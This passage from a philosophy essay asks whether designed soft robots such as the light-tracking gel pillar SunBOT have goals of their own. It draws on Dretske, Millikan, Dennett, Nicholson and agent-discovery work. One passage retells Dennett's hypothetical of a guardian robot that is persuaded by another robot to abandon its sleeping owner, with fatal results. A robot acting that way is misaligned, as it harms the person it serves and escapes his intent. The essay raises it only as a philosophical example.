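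| Behaviour | Did the makers want it? | Did they include anything to produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| SunBOT faces the lamp | yes | yes, a gel that shrinks on its lit side |
| The first loose gel pillar swings | no | no |
| OsciBot swims away from the lamp | yes | yes, a strip that swings |
| AMOLF's hopping robot turns at obstacles | they had hoped for something like it | apparently not |
| AMOLF's hopping robot follows a light | yes | yes, two light sensors |
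| The first ribbon snaps at a wall | apparently not at first | apparently not |
| The later ribbon leaves a maze | yes | yes, ends of different widths |

All seven behaviours follow from the robot's make-up and surroundings. Premise 2 is also true of all seven if it means only that the makers' actions caused the robot to have its make-up. But if it means that the makers gave the robot that make-up in order to produce the behaviour, it is false of the first swinging pillar and probably of the first ribbon's snap. The sceptic needs this stronger meaning, because only it would explain why the make-up suits the outcome.

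Being unplanned is no evidence that a robot's behaviour is directed at a goal. A refrigerator hums although nobody wanted it to, and humming is not its goal. The hopping robot does not keep a set distance from walls, and after a random turn it may hit the same wall again. If an unplanned behaviour is directed at something, the direction did not come from the makers' wishes, but a defender of robot goals needs other evidence that it is directed.

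Conversely, the later ribbon's makers wanted it to escape from mazes, but nothing in the ribbon responds to whether it is inside or outside one. It rolls in curves and snaps off walls until it happens to reach a way out, and on an open hot plate it keeps rolling. The sceptic seems right that escaping is not the ribbon's goal, but this has nothing to do with its having a designer, since an identical ribbon formed by accident would be no more directed at the exit.

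### Whether a mechanism excludes a purpose

Premise 3 comes from an older argument about people. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who criticised Rosenblueth and Wiener) proposed that we explain behaviour by its purpose when the fact that a goal requires the behaviour is enough to bring it about. SunBOT seems to pass this test, because its pillar leans left whenever it has to do so to face the lamp.

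But Taylor also required this kind of law to be basic. If deeper laws that mention no goal explain why it holds, the behaviour is not purposive in his sense. SunBOT does not meet this requirement, because heat, water and shade explain why it leans as it must to face the lamp. Taylor thought that only research could show whether animals and people meet the requirement.

Norman Malcolm made a related argument in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968). Suppose the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof, and he climbs a ladder to get it. Suppose too that physiologists can explain his every movement by the state of his nerves and muscles. Given that state, he was bound to climb. Malcolm concluded that the man's desire for the hat would then have played no part in his climbing.

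Malcolm rejected the reply that physiology only explains how wanting a hat moves the body. He thought it true by the meaning of the words that people who want something, and believe a certain action will get it, tend to act that way if nothing stops them. Such a truth cannot depend on what scientists discover about nerves, so nerves cannot be what makes it hold. Malcolm thought there was something incoherent in asserting that mechanism is true of people, because asserting something is itself a purposive act. He did not infer that people have no purposes.

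Alvin Goldman replied in *The Compatibility of Mechanism and Purpose* (1969) that a want and a state of the nervous system can both correctly explain an action if laws of nature connect them. The state of the man's nervous system may have been enough to make him climb. But if he had not wanted the hat, his nervous system would have been in a different state and he would have stayed on the ground.

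We can give a similar reply to a sceptic who says that SunBOT's pillar would have bent towards the lamp whatever its goal was. If the pillar's goal consists in how the gel corrects itself, we cannot change the goal without changing the gel. A pillar with the goal of facing away from lamps would need a different material, such as a gel that swelled where light struck it, and it would bend the other way.

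Jaegwon Kim took up the dispute in *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion* (1989), arguing that one event cannot have two explanations that are both complete and independent of each other. If the man's nerves fully explain his climb, and his wants are something separate that merely accompanies them, then the wants explain nothing about the climb. A death from two bullets that arrive together might seem to have two such explanations, but it is hard to believe that every purposeful movement is a coincidence of that kind. Kim concluded that wants must be identical to physical states of the brain or depend on them.

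Kim's argument does count against the idea that SunBOT's goal is an additional cause that helps push the pillar over. Heat and shade are enough to do that, so premise 3 would correctly rule out such a goal. But on the feedback account the goal consists in the way the loop corrects errors, and on Dennett's account it belongs to a real pattern in the behaviour. In neither case is the goal independent of the mechanism.

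We can explain why each car in a traffic jam stops by pointing to the car in front of it, without mentioning the jam. That explanation is complete, yet the jam exists, because it consists of those cars. Premise 3 is therefore false as a general rule, because leaving something out of an explanation does not show that it doesn't exist. To rule out a goal, the sceptic has to show that the mechanism contains nothing a goal could consist of. That is easier to show for the ribbon's supposed goal of escaping than for SunBOT's goal of facing the light, because only SunBOT corrects itself when it strays from its outcome.

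### Happening because of what it leads to

Larry Wright, an American philosopher, had a different way of fitting goals and causes together. According to his *Teleological Explanations* (1976), a system does B for the sake of G if and only if

- B tends to bring about G, and
- B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl because gravity pulls it, not because rolling gets it there. SunBOT's bending tends to make it face the lamp, and in one sense the bending occurs because of that tendency, since the makers chose the gel for it. On this reading, the designers don't take away SunBOT's goal, because their choice makes the second condition true.

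OsciBot's gel strip swings because swinging propels it, since the team used that movement to make a swimmer. The first gel pillar to swing did not do so for that reason. Two strips of the same gel could therefore make the same movement while only one made it for the sake of swimming. Some readers will accept this, since two identical stones can differ in that someone uses one as a doorstop. Others will think it describes only the maker's purpose and nothing about the strip.

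The second condition can also be read without reference to the makers, as requiring that a thing's movement depend on what would bring about the outcome. The pillar meets this requirement. It bends left when the lamp is on its left, but it would not have done so if the lamp had been on its right, because bending left would not have made it face the lamp. A pillar formed by a freak accident would also meet the requirement, although nobody chose its gel. But the marble may meet it too, since it rolls left only from places where rolling left takes it to the bottom, so the equilibrium problem returns.

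Christopher Boorse objected in 1976 to Wright's similar formula for functions. Suppose gas leaks from a hose in a laboratory and knocks out the scientist who would have mended it. The leak continues because it knocks him out, but knocking him out is not its function. So meeting Wright's formula is not enough to give something a function, and meeting his formula for goals may not be enough to give it a goal.

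### Reasoning backwards without causing backwards

Wright's second condition can also seem to imply that a later event causes an earlier one. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) quotes Nagel, who regarded the belief that future events bring themselves about as "a species of superstition". The essay answers that past experience guides goal-directed behaviour. People looking for lost car keys rely on what they have already learned, and finding the keys later does not cause the search. The essay also repeats Sommerhoff's example of a rat that has learned its way to the food in a maze. If someone floods the maze, the rat will swim to the food, guiding its new movements by what it learned on foot.

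SunBOT has no experiences to learn from, but McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief‑Goal Psychology*, offer an explanation that does not need any. They imagine an "ultra-scientist" who understands physical matter but has no concept of wanting or believing. She studies a blob one centimetre wide that starts each trial at the same place on the floor. A ball rolls down a rugged slope and drops from one of two chutes, ten centimetres apart, within five seconds. The blob never exceeds a certain speed, yet in more than 90% of trials it is directly under the correct chute by then. She sees only where the blob starts and finishes, and wants to predict which side of the floor's middle line it will be on after three seconds.

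She can do so by working from both ends. Suppose, for simplicity, that the blob starts on the line, midway between the chutes, and never moves faster than 2 centimetres a second, and that the ball will fall from the right-hand chute, 5 centimetres from the line.

- After three seconds, the blob must be within 6 centimetres of its starting point.
- It must also be within 4 centimetres of the chute, or it could not get there in the remaining two seconds. That puts it between 1 and 9 centimetres to the right of the line.

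Both conditions hold only between 1 and 6 centimetres to the right, so the blob will be on the right. If its top speed were 3 centimetres a second, it could be slightly to the left at that moment and still arrive in time, so she could not be sure which side it would be on.

McGregor and Chrisley call this temporal interpolation, and it also works for SunBOT. If we know that the pillar will face a lamp at 90 degrees after 3.5 seconds and that it never bends faster than 40 degrees a second, we can infer that it must have bent at least 50 degrees one second before the end. We infer the earlier event from the later one, but causes still come before their effects. If a train always reaches York at noon, we can infer that it is near York at 11.55, but its arrival does not cause it to be there. The inference is justified because the system has reached the same outcome many times before.

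They then let the scientist consider what can affect the blob. Sometimes the best prediction is that a system will do what would bring about the outcome if the world were different. They compare this with a well-known test of children's understanding, in which Sally puts a marble in a box and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Most adults expect Sally to look in the first box, where she would find the marble if nobody had moved it. The imagined world then serves as a belief, and the outcome in that world serves as a goal. Something similar applies to SunBOT when its light comes from a mirror, since it should bend as it would have to if the lamp were behind the mirror.

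None of this makes goals indispensable. Interpolation also predicts where a marble will be as it rolls to the bottom of a bowl, and McGregor and Chrisley accept that a scientist who knew the blob's inner workings might use them to make the same prediction. Their argument shows that an explanation that mentions an outcome need not be superstitious. It can be ordinary physical reasoning, even if an engineer who knows the mechanism doesn't need it.

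### What sets it off and what made it that way

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause, which correspond closely to the sceptic's first two premises. A triggering cause sets off a process, while a structuring cause is whatever made the system respond to the trigger in that way. When someone presses a key and a cursor moves, the key press is the triggering cause, and the structuring cause is the work of the people who built and programmed the computer. Similarly, a laser triggers SunBOT's bending, and the structuring cause is the work of Qian and colleagues.

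Dretske's treatment of the thermostat supports the sceptic better than premise 3 does. The curve of the thermostat's metal strip indicates the temperature of the room, and a bend in the strip turns on the boiler because an engineer who knew this connected the strip to the boiler. So what the strip indicates matters only through the engineer's knowledge and wishes. Dretske concluded that the meaning of the strip's state does not itself explain what the thermostat does.

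He thought that learning is different. Suppose a bird eats a bitter butterfly, is sick, and afterwards avoids butterflies that look like it. A brain state indicates that such a butterfly is near, and this state now makes the bird turn away. It came to have this effect because of what it indicated when the bird was sick. The connection came from the bird's own history rather than from an engineer, so what the state indicates helps to explain the behaviour.

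Someone could object that the strip was equally useful for what it indicates, so it should not matter that an engineer's thinking led to the connection. One reply is that an engineer who wrongly believed that the strip indicated temperature would have connected it anyway, so the belief explains the connection. By contrast, the bird's brain state would not have gained its effect if it had never occurred with bitter butterflies. But this reply is weaker when engineers test what they build. If a team tries several gels and keeps the one that tracks the light, the actual tracking helps to explain why that gel is in the tank, and the trials would probably have exposed a false belief about it.

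By Dretske's standard, SunBOT is like the thermostat, because nothing that happens to the pillar changes how it responds to light. Some soft robots are closer to the bird. *Embodied computation for emergent goal-oriented behavior in soft robots* (Schomaker, 2026) describes a robot with several connected limbs, each with its own sensing, a short memory and a little computing power. No limb has a model of the whole body. Each varies the timing of its strokes partly at random and learns which timing works, until the limbs together carry the robot towards a light. If damage or a change in the limbs makes the old timing useless, the robot finds another.

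Here part of the structuring cause lies in the robot's own past. A limb keeps a certain rhythm because of the results that rhythm had, and Schomaker did not choose the rhythm. The sceptic can say that the goal is still the designer's, because Schomaker chose that the robot should learn to approach light. But the bird's tendency to be put off its food by being sick also evolved without the bird choosing it.

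### If physics and design rule out goals, so do physics and evolution

The same argument can be made about people. Everything a person does follows from her make-up and surroundings, and her make-up results from evolution, growth and upbringing. If a full explanation that mentions no goal of hers gives us no reason to credit her with one, then people have no goals either. Nearly everyone rejects this conclusion, so they must reject one of the premises, and that premise may be false of robots too. A sceptic could accept that nobody has goals, but then lacking goals would not distinguish robots from people.

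Comoretto similarly notes, in a footnote to the thesis, that either designers or evolution can define the task a system carries out. To apply the argument to robots but not to people, the sceptic has to find a difference between the two cases.

People may differ from simple robots in that their behaviour does not follow from physics, and Malcolm's and Taylor's arguments allow this. But human purposes would then depend on a gap in physiology that researchers may close. It seems strange that a discovery about nerves could show that nobody ever climbed a ladder to fetch a hat.

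A more promising reply is that people know about their own goals in another way. A woman on her way to the station knows where she means to go without inferring it from her movements. This gives her a reason to credit herself with a goal even if physiologists can explain every step. The reply distinguishes people who can say what they intend from SunBOT, since premise 3 considers only whether goals are needed to explain behaviour. It does not help with frogs or newborn babies, whose goals we infer from what they do.

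Dretske bases his distinction on learning, which does not separate living things from machines. Natural selection explains why there are moths that dive when they hear a bat. On Dretske's view, it does not give the state inside a particular moth its own role in explaining the dive, because that moth did not learn to dive from what the state indicated. An inborn reflex therefore belongs with the thermostat, while Schomaker's robot is at least close to the bird. Anyone who thinks the diving moth has the goal of escaping needs a reason other than a lack of learning to deny SunBOT a goal.

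Most people probably think the difference is that designers have purposes and evolution has none. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* compares natural selection to a sculptor's chisel, which removes marble without a vision of the statue. This difference is real, but it doesn't support premise 3. We can explain the moth without mentioning anyone's goal, whereas a full account of why SunBOT exists has to mention what its makers wanted. If being explicable without goals counted against having one, it would count more against the moth than against the robot.

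Because the makers had purposes, the goal might belong to them rather than to the machine. If a sceptic argues that it does, they accept that a goal is part of the explanation, and so have given up the claim that design leaves a goal nothing to explain.

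## Whether a designed goal is the machine's or its maker's

SunBOT's makers wanted to harvest sunlight, and they built a pillar that turns to face a lamp. People can want different things from one machine, and none of those things need match what the machine does when something disturbs it. This is a reason to doubt that the goal, if the turning has one, belongs to the makers and that the pillar only carries it out, as a letter carries its writer's message.

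The user also has a purpose, which is what they want from the pillar now. Both the designer's purpose and the user's can differ from the outcome the pillar corrects towards. For simplicity we can call that outcome "facing the light", although the pillar more directly regulates its temperature.

| Situation | Designer's purpose | User's purpose | What the pillar corrects towards |
|---|---|---|---|
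| A teacher shows a class how plants bend | harvesting sunlight | teaching a lesson | facing the lamp |
| A powerful floodlight shines on a solar collector at night | harvesting sunlight | harvesting sunlight | facing the floodlight |
| A gardener reads the hour from the pillar's lean | harvesting sunlight | telling the time | facing the sun |

The teacher has a purpose that the designers did not. The floodlight draws the pillar towards something neither its designers nor its owner wanted it to face. When the clocks go forward, the gardener wants the pillar to show a different hour, but it leans as it did the day before.

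So the outcome the pillar corrects towards doesn't depend on what anyone wants at the time. But this doesn't show that the goal is the pillar's own, because its makers' wishes explain why it corrects this way.

### Kant's watch and machines that serve someone else

In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant compared organisms with watches. In a watch, as in a tree, all the parts contribute to the working of the whole, but no part of a watch produces or maintains the others. A tree grows by taking in material from outside, its parts keep one another going, and it came from another tree of the same kind. Kant called such a thing a natural purpose, meaning that it is both cause and effect of itself. A watch exists because someone had an idea of a watch and built one, so its purpose comes from that person's plan.

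By this standard SunBOT is like the watch, since its gold particles do not make gel and its gel does not replace lost gold. But a watch whose hands are pushed forward an hour stays an hour fast, whereas SunBOT's pillar, if turned away from the lamp, turns back to face it. Anyone who uses Kant's contrast to deny SunBOT a goal has to explain why the way a thing's parts are produced should decide whether its movements are directed.

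Kant himself thought only that the idea of a natural purpose guides our study of organisms, without telling us what they are really like. Gambarotto and Nahas (2022), in *Teleology and the Organism*, find that later thinkers have developed his view in two directions. Some treat talk of purpose as a tool for discovering mechanisms, while others see the beginnings of a radically new way of thinking about living things. If the first group is right, Kant's contrast cannot show that trees really have goals and machines do not.

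Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, treats the contrast as a fact about organisms and machines themselves. He calls organisms intrinsically purposive because they act on their own behalf, and machines extrinsically purposive because they work towards ends that are useful to their makers or users. He quotes Peter McLaughlin's comparison between an elephant's heart and the pump in an air conditioner. The heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, while the pump moves coolant to help the machine perform well, which benefits the owner. SunBOT's gold particles are like the pump because they help the pillar bend, which is useful to whoever wants the sunlight.

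Nicholson says that Rosenblueth and Wiener confused purposiveness with behaviour when they argued that machines with feedback are as purposive as animals. Two things can behave alike for very different reasons. Jacques de Vaucanson's eighteenth-century mechanical duck seemed to eat grain and digest it, but after his death investigators found that its droppings had been loaded beforehand.

The duck shows that a brief look at behaviour can mislead, but its audience only watched it perform. If they had fed it dyed grain, or no grain at all, they would have seen that the droppings did not depend on the food. When experimenters move SunBOT's lamp, by contrast, the pillar changes its lean to match. The duck is therefore a good reason to test how a machine responds to changes before deciding what it is doing, but a weaker reason to say that no test could show what its behaviour is directed at.

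The claim about who benefits also doesn't show who has the goal. A bodyguard acts for the client's benefit, but protecting the client is still the bodyguard's goal. Nicholson notes that when people use domesticated animals and plants for human purposes, the organisms gain a further function but keep their own ends. He could reply that the bodyguard and the animal already have ends of their own, while a machine has none because its activity does not keep it in existence. That reply relies on self-maintenance and no longer on who made the machine.

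Nicholson does not think that being made by someone rules out having ends of one's own. If biologists built a living cell from scratch and it then maintained and repaired itself, he would count it as acting on its own behalf. His view therefore does not support the claim that SunBOT lacks a goal simply because engineers made it.

### Meaning that depends on its users

The American philosopher John Searle drew a related distinction about intentionality, the property of being about something or directed at it. A person's thought about Paris has intrinsic intentionality, while a map of Paris has derived intentionality, because it is about Paris only through the people who draw and read maps. In other cases we only speak as if there were intentionality, for example when we say that a stream wants to reach the sea. In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, Nanay (2006) summarises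 the argument that people have drawn from this, that computers do not really think because their intentionality is parasitic on the programmer's.

A vending machine is a good example of derived intentionality. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes one built in the United States to accept quarters. When a coin passes its tests, the machine enters a state called Q. A worthless disc of the right size, weight and metal also puts it into Q. We call that a mistake only because the machine's designers, owners and users want it to detect quarters.

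Suppose someone moves the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coins minted between 1966 and 1984 trigger the same response as American quarters. If a drinks company chose the machine because it can detect those coins, state Q is now correct when a quarter-balboa goes in and mistaken when an American quarter does, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. If the machine reached Panama by accident, Dennett thinks that its first response to a quarter-balboa means nothing, though the response would start to mean something as soon as someone chose the machine to detect those coins.

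SunBOT's function can change in the same way. When the gardener starts to use it as a clock, its function becomes telling the time. But it still corrects towards the same outcome, whereas the vending machine doesn't correct anything when it accepts a coin, so only people's wishes could make state Q about quarters. The pillar would still turn back to the light if its makers lost interest in solar energy and nobody else knew it existed.

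"Derived" can describe either where a thing came from or what it still depends on. An heir's money came from her aunt, but it is hers even after everyone has forgotten the aunt. The lines on a map, by contrast, would mean nothing if nobody had ever used them as a map. The direction of SunBOT's behaviour came from its makers but, like the heir's money, no longer depends on them. This comparison does not settle whether SunBOT owns its goal, because an heir is already someone who can own things.

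Searle's defender can therefore say that the SunBOT pillar has a purpose derived from its makers and a merely as-if desire for light. The pillar plainly doesn't desire light as a person would. But the as-if category is so broad that it also includes the stream, although only the pillar uses a signal from its own state to control the supply of energy that turns it back when it strays. If the word "goal" requires a mind, the defender still needs another word for this difference.

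### A robot that guards its sleeping owner

Dennett's most famous reply to the view that machines have only derived goals begins with someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century. The only way to live that long is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for more than 400 years, and the sleeper can't rely on distant descendants to provide them.

A capsule left in one well-chosen place, like a plant, could not move if someone decided to build a motorway through the site. So the sleeper builds a giant robot to carry the capsule, find energy and escape from danger. Nobody will be awake to steer it, so it has to make its own plans. It may meet similar robots that compete for the same supplies, and will then have to work out whether to cooperate with them.

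In Dennett's story, the robot forms secondary goals based on its judgement of what will keep the sleeper safe. Some may take a century to carry out, and some may be bad ideas. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission for a different cause, with fatal results for the sleeper. Anyone who thinks that artefacts have only derived intentionality has to say that even this robot never really plans or decides, and has only the purposes that come from its role as the sleeper's protector.

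This is difficult to accept once the robot has changed sides, because its new goal is not the sleeper's and the sleeper never intended it to have that goal. Dretske, who thought learning made a special difference, told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality but could not have it when first made. The story gives us a reason to reject the rule that no artefact can have goals of its own, but no reason to think that SunBOT has them, since SunBOT is a gel pillar that neither learns nor forms new goals.

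Dennett then applies the rule to people. The biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as survival machines for their genes. Like the robot's sleeping owner, genes cannot act quickly or intelligently for themselves, and bodies that look after them have spread. People may pursue goals that do nothing for their genes, just as the robot may abandon its owner. If a robot's goals are merely derived because it exists to serve something else, then ours are too. Dennett accepts this conclusion, and thinks a shopping list in someone's head is no more intrinsically about groceries than a list on paper.

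Unlike the sleeper, genes and natural selection have no purposes to pass on. Dennett admits that it seems strange for real purposes to come from merely apparent ones. He answers that selection can favour a design for one reason rather than another without anyone or anything representing the reason. For example, hearts spread because they circulate blood, not because of their rhythm, though nobody made that choice.

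If human goals are real even though they came from a process with no goals, then a goal does not have to come from an earlier goal. Someone who accepts this can't argue that, because all goals have to start in a mind, SunBOT's goal must really be its makers'.

A newly hatched cuckoo shows how a goal can be separate from the reason for it. It rolls the other eggs out of the nest, which removes competitors for food, but it surely has no idea of this benefit. Dennett asks how far the reason belongs to the cuckoo and how far it is only the reason the behaviour evolved, and he does not expect an all-or-nothing answer. SunBOT's makers designed it to face the light so that it would collect energy, and that reason is entirely theirs. The pillar's own behaviour can still be directed at the outcome of facing the light.

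Nanay objects that natural selection does not explain our minds the way a programmer's work explains a program. He reports an argument by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Suppose an animal has a daughter, who gains a useful trait through a mutation, and a son, who lacks the trait and dies. The daughter passes the trait to her child. The child has the trait because of the mutation and inheritance, and would have had it even if the uncle had lived. Selection removed the uncle but does not seem to explain anything about the child. Other philosophers reply that selection over many generations helps explain such traits, and Nanay treats the dispute as open.

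His other objection would stand even if that dispute went Dennett's way. A corkscrew has the function of opening bottles because someone designed it, or corkscrews of its type, to do so. But natural selection acted on the hearts of my ancestors, so to explain what my heart is for we must first say what makes it the same type of thing as theirs. Nanay rejects three answers:

- Sameness of function would make the explanation circular, because function is what we are trying to explain.
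- Sameness of shape fails because a fish's heart has one auricle and an amphibian's has two, and because a malformed heart is still a heart.
- Descent through copied genes puts an eagle's wing in the same type as an ancient amphibian's foreleg. If we try to separate them by counting only ancestors that selection favoured for the same effect, he thinks we have brought function back in.

That last step is less damaging than he suggests, because we can find out what effect selection favoured in a line of forelimbs without first deciding what forelimbs are for. The account may therefore need only the history it began with. In any case, Nanay says his argument does not show that computers cannot think. At most it shows that design determines a machine's function more directly than selection determines ours, and a machine with a function may still lack a goal.

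### A pillar that nobody made

The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed the idea that a thing's history determines its function. On her 1984 selected-effect account, the function is the effect that explains why people or natural selection kept things of that kind. A heart pumps blood and makes a sound, but only the pumping helps explain why animals still have hearts. Things with such a function must belong to what she calls a reproductively established family, as hearts do through inheritance. SunBOT pillars made to one recipe form a similar family, and the team kept that recipe because the pillars tracked light.

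This deals well with the crooked pillar, which always settles ten degrees to one side of the lamp. The team kept the recipe because other pillars made from it faced the light, so the crooked one fails to do what pillars of its kind are for.

Suppose that polymer, gold and water come together in a pool by accident and form an exact duplicate of SunBOT. Nobody designed it or copied it from the original, and nobody has ever seen it. When sunlight strikes it, it bends until its tip points at the sun. It follows the sun across the sky, and if a falling branch knocks it aside, it turns back toward the light.

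On the selected-effect account, the duplicate has no function, because nothing ever selected it or anything like it for tracking light. If seeking the light means having that function, only SunBOT seeks the light, even though nobody could tell the two pillars apart by experiment.

This is not enough to refute the account, since some facts do depend on history. A perfect forgery of a banknote is not money, because whether a note is genuine depends partly on where it came from. But when we say that SunBOT's behaviour is directed at the light, we are describing what it will do when someone moves the lamp, and that description is equally true of the duplicate.

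Suppose a walker finds the duplicate and decides to use it in a solar collector. It then acquires a function, as the vending machine did in Panama. But its gel responds as it did that morning, so it would be odd to say that it has only now begun to turn towards the light for the sake of facing it. Similarly, the mutation in Sober's example helped the daughter to survive before selection had favoured it. On the selected-effect account, the trait had no function in her, although it already did what would later become its function.

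A duplicate with a crooked tip is an even better test. SunBOT's makers can say that a crooked pillar they produce has gone wrong. But one that formed by accident hasn't failed at anything, because it was never supposed to face the light. So a pillar's history matters to whether it is faulty, though it seems not to affect where the pillar returns when something disturbs it.

| View | The original SunBOT | The accidental duplicate | What the view has to answer |
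|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's purpose supplies the goal | has the goal | has none | why the goal survives when the makers lose interest |
| The goal is a selected effect | has the goal | has none | why adopting the duplicate should change what it seeks |
| A goal requires a mind | has only a derived goal | behaves only as if it had one | how the duplicate differs from a stream |
| The goal is what feedback corrects towards | has the goal | has the goal | why a crooked SunBOT is faulty |
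| The goal is part of a useful description | has the goal | has the goal | why a description without a goal isn't just as good |

Nicholson rejects the selected-effect account because he thinks it is too narrow for physiology and molecular biology, where scientists talk about functions without directly studying history. But the duplicate is awkward for him too, because he says that a system's purposiveness depends on its internal organisation. The two pillars have the same organisation, yet only SunBOT has a maker whose ends it could serve. He could reply that internal organisation decides whether a thing has ends of its own, and that a thing without them has a purpose only if an outsider gives it one. The duplicate would then have no purpose until the walker came along.

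### The thermostat and the people who built it

It may be a mistake to choose between the machine and its maker, since we could treat them as one system. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *Discovering Agents*, defining agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule of behaviour, if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks it perfectly, but would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to make the most profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

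Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but ice makes it slip the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and otherwise in the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is in the left-hand square 90% of the time, these chances swap. They also swap if the cheese stays put but the ice makes the mouse slip three times out of four. A mouse that finds out about either change, for example through repeated trials, and then heads left passes the test. It chose its direction because of what that direction led to.

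Suppose someone replaces a heater with a machine that cools the room. The existing thermostat still switches the machine on when the room is too cold, and so makes the room colder. Because it does not adapt, Kenton and colleagues say it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. They make a similar point about AI programs that learn by trial and error, because the training process adapts but the finished program usually does not.

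We can devise a similar test for SunBOT. Suppose a motor swings the lamp two degrees further away for every degree the pillar bends towards it, and two degrees back for every degree the pillar bends away. If the lamp starts at 30 degrees and the pillar bends 10 degrees towards it, the lamp moves to 50 degrees, so the error grows from 30 degrees to 40. To face the lamp, the pillar would have to bend 30 degrees the other way, which would bring the lamp round to the same angle. SunBOT would keep bending towards its lit side. If its makers had known about the motor, they would have looked for a gel that swells in the light.

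SunBOT thus passes the test only when its makers are included. The accidental duplicate also fails on its own, and it has no makers to include. Schomaker's many-limbed robot comes closer to passing by itself, because it can learn a new rhythm when its limbs change.

The test shows that SunBOT cannot change how it pursues an outcome, which is an important limit. It does not show that the pillar's goal belongs to the larger system. The makers would pass the test without the pillar, and almost any tool passes once we include its maker. If all bottles had screw tops, the corkscrew's designer would have designed something else, but a corkscrew pursues nothing. Including the creation process therefore removes the difference between a thermostat and a corkscrew. Animals with fixed reflexes raise the same problem. A moth that dives by reflex to escape bats would still dive if diving began to take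 it towards them, although natural selection might change its descendants.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, also denies that a thermostat is an agent, but for a different reason. To classify AI assistants that act for people, he proposes that every agent needs five things, including standing intentions, perception and the ability to revise what it does after feedback. The thermostat lacks "significance appraisal", which means weighing how much a situation matters using more than the present input. It compares a reading of 17 °C with its setting of 20 °C, but does not consider whether a cold house matters more when a baby is asleep upstairs than when the family is on holiday.

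Someone has nevertheless told the thermostat what to maintain, and Ferreira counts its setting as a minimal mandate, meaning an authorisation to act on someone's behalf. He therefore calls the thermostat a delegated system, not a delegated agent. This classification doesn't depend on where its goal came from. In his scheme, a system whose goals first came from outside can still be an autonomous agent, provided that nobody now holds a mandate over it.

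A thermostat that learned to work a cooler would meet Kenton and colleagues' requirement but not Ferreira's, because it could learn the new rule without weighing how much anything mattered. Ferreira's paper is a theoretical proposal without experiments, and his requirements suit the assistants he has in mind. They set a high standard for being an agent, and a thermostat that doesn't meet it may still have behaviour directed at 20 °C.

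### If a system's purpose is whatever it does

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, took the opposite view from those who look to the maker, holding that "the purpose of a system is what it does". He thought it pointless to say that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. For example, if a company claims to value safety but its workers keep getting hurt, Beer would judge it by the injuries.

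The maxim is sensible advice for investigating organisations. It also gives SunBOT and its accidental duplicate the same purposes, which the appeal to makers cannot do. But taken literally, it gives SunBOT too many. SunBOT warms the water around it, casts a shadow on the floor of its tank and faces the lamp, so all three would count as purposes. Facing the lamp is the only one of these outcomes to which SunBOT returns when disturbed, and the maxim does not capture that difference.

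Beer's maxim also leaves no room for failure. The crooked pillar always points ten degrees away from the lamp, so by the maxim that is its purpose, and its makers can't call it a fault. We also couldn't say that Wiener and Bigelow's wartime aircraft predictor had failed, since its purpose would be whatever it did.

Beer's own examples show the problem. His home in west Wales was forty miles from a mainline station, and the small train that took him there was noisy and had no smoking carriage. He concluded that the railway network's purpose was to discourage him from travelling, and that the train's purpose was to stop him working or smoking. He knew these conclusions might sound absurd, and took them to support the idea that "purpose is imputed to a system by its observer". But a passenger who liked trains could give the same network a different purpose, and we could not use the maxim to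 decide which of them was right.

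## Whether a goal requires something at stake for the system

Missing the light does SunBOT no harm. If someone wedges the pillar so that it faces a wall all afternoon, its owner collects less energy, but the gel is undamaged. A sunflower seedling kept in the dark uses up its reserves and dies. Some philosophers think this difference decides whether a system has a goal. On their view, an outcome is a system's own goal only if reaching it helps to keep the system in existence, so that failure harms the system itself. Nicholson's contrast between organisms and machines rests on the same idea, which doesn't depend on who built the system.

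### Serving a purpose and having one

In a 1953 essay, later included in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas accused Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A homing torpedo serves the purpose of the crew that fires it. Its microphones steer its rudder, but for Jonas, connecting a sensor to a rudder doesn't give the torpedo a purpose of its own. An animal also senses and moves, but it moves because it wants something, and it wants things because it has needs.

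Jonas traced those needs to metabolism. A living body constantly replaces its own material and soon ceases to exist if it stops. A machine continues to exist when it is idle. SunBOT, for example, can stand idle in the dark and bend again when the lamp comes back on.

But stopping isn't always fatal to living things. A tardigrade, a microscopic animal, can dry out, suspend almost all its metabolism for years and revive in a drop of water. Jonas's defenders can reply that the tardigrade built the body that survives the drought, and has to feed and repair it after reviving. That seems right, but it changes the argument. On this account, the tardigrade differs from SunBOT because it makes and repairs itself, rather than because it must never stop.

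### Robots that found the light again

Ezequiel Di Paolo, who works on artificial life and cognitive science, applied Jonas's criticism to robots in *Organismically-Inspired Robotics* (2003). By then, many engineers had given up detailed central plans and were building robots that sense and move in one continuous loop. Di Paolo argued that closing the loop does not make anything meaningful to the robot. A light-seeking robot responds to light, but its movements have no effect on whether it survives. The experimenter decides that approaching the light is a success, so if someone crossed the wires and the robot fled from light, nothing about the robot would make that a mistake.

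Di Paolo had already tried to build something closer to an organism, in experiments he reported in 2000. People who wear goggles that swap left and right blunder about at first but adapt with practice. Inspired by this, he wanted robots that could recover from a similar disruption without any preparation for it.

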